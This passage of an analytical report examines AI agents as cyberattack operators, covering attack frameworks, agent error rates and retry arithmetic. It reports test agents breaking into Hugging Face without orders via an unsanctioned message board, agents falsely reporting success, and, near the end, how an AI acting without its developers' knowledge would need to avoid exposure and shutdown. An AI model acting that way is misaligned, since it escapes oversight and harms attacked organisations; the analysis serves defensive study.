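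- The second, a day later, reported on logins to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It still searched for the accounting data, so it collected nothing.
- The third, aimed at customers of the bank Chase, worked.

The second script's failure is more troubling, because whoever ran it would have seen what looked like results. But the AI may not have caused it. Huntress says the intruder had simply replaced the web addresses in the earlier script, which is the kind of mistake people make when they copy their own work. The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is also indirect, since Huntress relied on signs such as odd comments in the code and on AI tools' assessments. Another piece of apparently AI-written malware that Huntress found, a browser extension, had a wide range of working functions.

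More recent attackers have let agents issue the commands. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, coordinates several AI agents, with one planning and others carrying out short tasks. Microsoft reported on 25 November that criminal and state-sponsored groups had adopted it, according to *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT. One of these campaigns produced more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. In another case, the attackers were stealing data from a cloud service five minutes after they began looking for a way in.

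Microsoft considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the most reliable sign of an ARTEX attack. It also found decoys effective. For example, planted evidence that an attack has already succeeded leads the agents to stop. As with the false reports in the espionage campaign, the agent accepts a success that never happened. But failed logins alone are weak evidence of poor work, as the password guessing on Alata and colleagues' honeypot showed.

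In the largest known case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had ordered the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

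Judging by the dates, the agents made little effort at lasting secrecy. The intrusion was public five days after it began, while the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for 14 days. METR counted messages between agents, not alarms in Hugging Face's network. But the messages left investigators a written record of how the agents had worked together. Human teams have seldom left such a complete record, except when someone leaked their files.

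### Which errors agents share with people

The table compares human operators' errors with what is known about agents. "Observed" means a test or an investigation found it, and "inference" means it follows from how agents work but nobody here has measured it.

| Error | People | AI agents | Basis for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that fail | Common | Common | Observed |
| Effort wasted on decoys and dead ends | Common | Common | Observed |
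| Too much noise | Common | Common, and faster | Observed |
| Fatigue | Rises within hours | None, though long runs may cause other trouble | Inference |
| Private accounts and nicknames | Exposed many operators | None of their own | Inference |
| False reports of success | Occasional | Frequent in the 2025 campaign | Observed |
| Same mistake in many copies | Limited by differences between people | Likely | Partly observed |
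| Refusing to continue | Rare | Happens when safeguards are on | Observed |

AI agents and human hackers make similar errors at the most basic level. The agent in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* often got its tool calls wrong, and trainees often got their network scans wrong. In both cases, the important thing is whether the operator notices the error and changes something. GPT-5.5 did so after a ready-made attack failed in one attempt, but it had to start afresh in another attempt to write its own. The human intruders on the honeypots were similarly mixed, with some adapting after errors and others not.

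Agents don't get tired, and the Astra models' runs of 15 and 42 hours would have taken people several shifts. Long runs may cause agents to lose information, though. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so McFadyen and colleagues' method for long tasks replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. If the summary leaves out a password or a list of machines already tried, the agent no longer has that information. This risk is an inference, and the length of the successful Zero Energy runs suggests that the best models can cope with it.

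An agent also has no football forum account or phone number that could expose it, but the people behind it can still be exposed that way, and they still have to rent servers and spend the money. All the AI-written scripts in Huntress' cases contained Cyrillic characters, which may reflect the users' language or be a false trail. A company can also see what agents running on its service do, which is how Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign. No company watches freely downloadable models that people run on their own computers, but these models trailed the leading ones by about seven months on The Last Ones.

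People make false reports too. Mount Locker's operators tried to extort money with another company's data, and ransomware groups have reasons to exaggerate their lists of victims. But a person who types a stolen password usually sees whether it worked. An agent may report success without having checked, and any later step that relies on the report will fail. If a person or a test checks the result, the error only wastes time. In a campaign without a person, the error could be much more serious, since the agent might leave the network without the files it reported stealing. The ranges can't measure this effect because AISI told its models whether they had finished.

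Shared errors matter most when an attacker runs many copies of an agent to make up for its unreliability. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to overlook the same things, whereas human teams differ in their habits. The AgentCyberRange results are consistent with this, since repeated attempts brought only a small gain and seven different agents failed to use the wiki passwords. The Hugging Face agents are less clear evidence because the roughly 700 that took part in the same attack were in contact and may have persuaded one another.

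Copies of an agent resemble one another in their successes too. All 23 completed Astra runs succeeded and every GPT-5.6 Sol run failed, so repeating the attempt changed neither result. If that holds in real networks, a group gains much less from sending a hundred copies of an agent against one company than it would from a hundred independent attempts. It would gain more by sending each copy against a different company, since some will have a weakness the model can find.

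## Calculating how reliable an AI agent must be

Sending many copies of an agent makes sense only if a single copy will probably fail, and the usual argument that it will is that errors compound. Suppose an agent completes each step of a campaign 70% of the time and one failure ends the attempt. It gets through two steps 49% of the time and three steps 34%. For an attack of 32 steps, the length of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, its chance of success is 0.7³², or about one in 90,000.

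A much better agent has the same problem on a longer campaign. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a less than 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The forum post *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) applies the argument to hours. An agent that finishes a one-hour task half the time would finish a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

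The multiplication is correct, but it gives the chance of a campaign with no failed attempts, and human campaigns rarely go that well. The Warlock operator, for example, installed a tunnel only after three failed attempts. Wang and colleagues treat the multiplication only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and one error can make others more likely.

### Adding retries

Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *r* and ends the campaign with probability *f*, for example because the defenders throw the operator out. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the operator can try again.

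With *r* at 70% and *f* at 1%, 700 of 1,000 operators would pass a step on the first attempt, 10 would lose their campaign and 290 would stay where they were and try again. In every later round, those who pass would again outnumber those who lose by 70 to 1. Once nobody is left waiting, 70 of every 71 operators, or 98.6%, have passed the step. In general, the share that eventually passes is *r*/(*r* + *f*). Harmless failures don't affect this share because they only delay the result.

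A campaign of *N* steps succeeds if the operator passes every step, so its chance of success is (*r*/(*r* + *f*)) to the power *N*. With the same numbers, a 32-step campaign succeeds 63.5% of the time instead of once in 90,000 tries. An operator who completes it makes about 45 attempts on average, of which about 13 fail.

Retries don't remove the problem of length. The table keeps *r* at 70% and varies *f*.

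| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign (*f*) | Chance of passing one step | 32 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.2% | 41% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 63.5% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 80% | 24% |
| 0.24% | 99.7% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 96% | 75% |

To have an even chance of completing 200 steps when 30% of its attempts fail, an agent can make at most one campaign-ending error in about 410 attempts.

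### Fewer failures or fewer disasters

Only the ratio of *f* to *r* matters in this formula. Halving *f* has the same effect as doubling *r*, and an agent that already succeeds 70% of the time cannot double its success rate. Over 200 steps, halving *f* from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of success from 6% to 24%. Raising *r* from 70% to 90% raises it only to 11%. Even an agent that never failed harmlessly, with *r* at 99%, would get no further than 13%. (An agent with *r* at 20% is in a different position, because doubling its success rate is possible and would help as much as halving *f*.)

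The comparison changes in a closely watched network, where failed attempts attract attention and an agent gains a lot by getting things right the first time. Bejtlich's defender needs only one sign of the intruder, which a failed command can provide. Suppose defenders notice one in 20 otherwise harmless failures, and end the campaign when they do. The chance of completing 32 steps then falls from 63.5% to 33%. Halving *f* raises it to 41%, but increasing *r* to 90% raises it to 60%, because noticed failures now account for most of the campaigns that are cut short.

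The newest models seem to be improving faster at the attack itself than at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. The evasion score is closer to *f* than the other scores are, but it doesn't measure *f* directly, because an alarm ends a campaign only if someone responds to it.

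### When a retry is not a fresh chance

The retry formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance as the last. It is a simple case of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next event depends only on the present state. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit such chains to records of agent runs that end in either success or fatal failure, and test whether the agent's earlier history makes a difference. The chains passed this test on seven sets of runs produced under controlled conditions. The paper leaves the raw records of two well-known agent benchmarks for later work.

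Other evidence suggests that retries help less than the formula assumes. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tests agents on long tasks composed of many smaller ones and reports how often five models fixed failed goals on later attempts. At a workload labelled 64K, they fixed 84.4% of failures within three further checks and 87.9% within seven. If each retry had been an independent chance, 84.4% after three checks would have risen to about 99% after seven. At a workload about 16 times as large, the models fixed 69.6% within three checks and 73.0% within seven, where independent retries would have reached about 94%. The failures that remain after three checks are mostly ones the model can't fix by trying again.

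If an agent gives up after three attempts at a step, its 63.5% chance of completing 32 steps falls to 29%. With a limit of seven attempts, the chance stays at 63%. So an agent needs only a handful of retries per step if they are independent, and more retries help little if they are not.

Testing an agent without defenders can also hide how much it retries. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival test in a simulated world, one model had 468 attempts to choose a building site rejected before seven were accepted, a success rate of about 1.5%. Rejections had no penalty, so the model could keep trying until it succeeded. If each rejection had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the run, 468 rejections would have had a 37% chance of ending it.

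Most of the agents in *ASIWorld* eventually recovered from mistakes that produced an error message. They did worse when there was no sign of a problem, and tended to forget small final steps. Unnoticed failures like these matter more in long campaigns than mistyped commands do, because an agent that doesn't know it has failed won't retry.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs of agents on programming, computer-use and science tasks. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. A wrong step also made the next step 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. The study counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from a solution, so the 30.5% probably understates how often agents get past trivial errors. Programming agents often overlooked their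 mistakes but recovered because the software's responses exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck.

Wang and colleagues extend the multiplication argument to cover hidden errors. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance at every later step of becoming an irreversible failure. An agent that never corrects its errors survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. An agent with a 25% chance per step of correcting an error survives about 60% of the time. It corrects five errors for every one that becomes irreversible, so only about 0.5% of steps introduce an error that eventually ends the run. An agent can therefore lower *f* by noticing and correcting its errors, even if it makes just as many.

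The numbers in the illustration are invented. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, noticing was the weak point. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. (They looked only at failures, and an AI model did the annotation.)

### What the range results imply for each step

The formula also gives the success rate of a single step from the success rate of whole campaigns. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones for the first version of Mythos Preview, and later 6 in 10 for the newer version. Over 32 steps, these results imply success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. The per-step rates include retries, so they correspond to *r*/(*r* + *f*), not *r*.

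Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, and the margin becomes much wider over a longer campaign:

| Result on 32 steps | Rate per step | 95% range per step | Chance over 200 similar steps | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 91.9–98.7% | 0.05% | almost 0 to 7% |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 95.9–99.6% | 4% | 0.02% to 44% |

The steps also differ in difficulty. If the first version of Mythos Preview had failed at a constant rate of 3.7% per step, its seven unsuccessful attempts should have ended after about 12 steps on average, but they reached about 18. With only seven attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits a range in which the early steps are easy for the model and a few later ones stop it.

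The Astra models' results on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, have since superseded these. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The range has no fixed number of steps, but if it had 32, a 74% success rate, the lower limit after twelve successes in a row, would mean 99.0% reliability per step. An agent that reliable would complete 200 such steps about 15% of the time. A perfect score on a range of this length is therefore compatible with almost any success rate on a much longer campaign.

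All these rates leave out most of what *f* is supposed to measure, because nobody responded to alarms in AISI's ranges. In a defended network, the agent could also be thrown out. If the chance of that were 1% per step, the newer Mythos Preview's 60% would fall to about 43%. With the same risk, an agent that never got stuck would complete 32 steps 72% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time.

### Ord's constant failure rate

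In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many parts and the agent has to succeed at all of them. If the failure rate is constant, a one-hour task is equivalent to six ten-minute steps, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

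Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 he predicted. He considered the difference within the margin of error. He did not run a formal statistical test or claim that the result would hold for other kinds of tasks.

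People did not follow Ord's curve. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also offered another explanation, that the human data mix stronger and weaker people. The weaker ones drop out as tasks get longer, so the average declines more slowly than any one person's success rate.

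In January 2026, Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. He estimated about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. This convinced Ord, who was impressed that every model had a value below 1. Less than two weeks later, he gave up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

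The new curve did not settle how reliable agents are on short steps. Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as METR's, with each curve fitting better for seven models. But their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, and Ord called that horizon "deeply uncertain". Long campaigns depend on reliability of 99% or higher.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that neither Ord nor Hamilton could have learned from such curves whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose that some tasks of every length are easy for an agent and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate. The agent soon fails most of the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes come mainly from the easy ones. The average failure rate then seems to fall, even though the rate within each task stays constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

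Zhao avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs should both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same success rate should be more than twice as long. For the typical model in METR's newer data, it was about 1.6 times as long. None of Zhao's main tests gave clear evidence of a falling rate, and for five leading models in the older data the results suggested a rising one. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that runs of the same task don't influence each other. Zhao adds that a rising rate could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

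Another test, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), is less convincing as evidence against a constant rate. It claims that success falls faster than independent steps would predict, and cites a model that solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate predicts 33%. But the average for all ten models fell more slowly than a constant rate implies, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%.

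Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends largely on the task, so its average success rate can be misleading for a hacking campaign. If an agent passes each of 199 steps 99.9% of the time and the last one 20% of the time, it completes the campaign 16% of the time. Calculating from its average success rate of 99.5% per step would give 37%. Similarly, the attackers at the Saudi refinery got through the ordinary steps and failed at the controllers.

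### Are human hackers the right standard?

METR measured how reliably people completed each of its tasks, but it usually reports the length of task that AI models can complete at a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, criticizes this and compares the models with the measured human reliability instead. The case for this is strong in principle, because a standard that people don't meet is a poor test of whether a machine can do their work.

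For hacking, however, nobody has published *r* or *f* for people. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 56% of recognised ransomware attacks encrypted data. If those attacks had 32 steps, that rate implies the gangs passed each step 98.2% of the time, almost the same as the newer Mythos Preview's 98.4%. But this is not evidence that the two are equally reliable, because the number of steps is a guess, the gangs faced working defences, and the survey missed many attacks that defenders stopped early.

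The human standard may also be too strict. An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can accept a low success rate. With a 6% chance at each of 50 independent targets, at least one attack succeeds about 95% of the time. Failed attempts also cost little. Help Net Security reported that a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 such runs would cost about $8,400. A spy service that needs the files of one particular ministry can't spread its attempts across many targets.

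The 95% figure assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which may not be true for copies of one model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes it fail everywhere, and that it otherwise succeeds at 12% of targets. The average success rate is still 6%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attacks falls to about 50%. This example is hypothetical, but the unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that shared blind spots are common.

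Some evidence also suggests that extra copies of an agent are a poor substitute for a longer attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among several attempts helped least on software and mathematics tasks in which the agent's actions have lasting effects on its working environment, as they do in a network. *On economics of a s i agents*, another forum post, makes the stronger claim that dividing a long plan among several agents is always worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts with a high failure rate. That argument assumes that an agent's failure rate falls as it works, which Zhao disputes.

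An AI system acting without its developers' knowledge might need to be more reliable than human hackers, since exposure may get it shut off, while a state shelters its exposed officers. Suppose that 1% of attempts end the campaign and another 1% expose the operator. The sheltered team can continue after exposure, so its *f* is 1% and a 32-step campaign succeeds 63.5% of the time. If exposure ends the AI system's campaign, its *f* is 2% and the chance of success is 41%. Over 200 steps, the chances are 6% for the team and 0.4% for the AI system. No study has tested this, and the equal rates are an assumption.

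A criminal can tolerate a low success rate by attacking many targets, but each additional attack makes an AI system that must stay unnoticed more likely to be exposed. If each campaign had a 5% chance of revealing the system to its developers, 50 campaigns would have a 92% chance of revealing it. A criminal who ran the same 50 campaigns from a rented server might lose the server and carry on.

Developers don't always notice at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had finished a week before OpenAI established that they were probably its own. If a model runs on computers its developers don't control, they may be unable to shut it off even after they find out.

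Human teams also differ in their tools and habits, so a defender who learns to recognise one team has learned little about the others. Copies of an agent are likely to leave similar traces. In 2009, Lockheed Martin's defenders blocked an attack that used a previously unknown flaw because the attacker had reused an address and a backdoor. Defenders who share such details about one copy could block many others, including some that haven't made a mistake. The increase in *f* would depend on how quickly defenders share what they find and how much the copies vary their methods, and nobody has measured either for AI agents.
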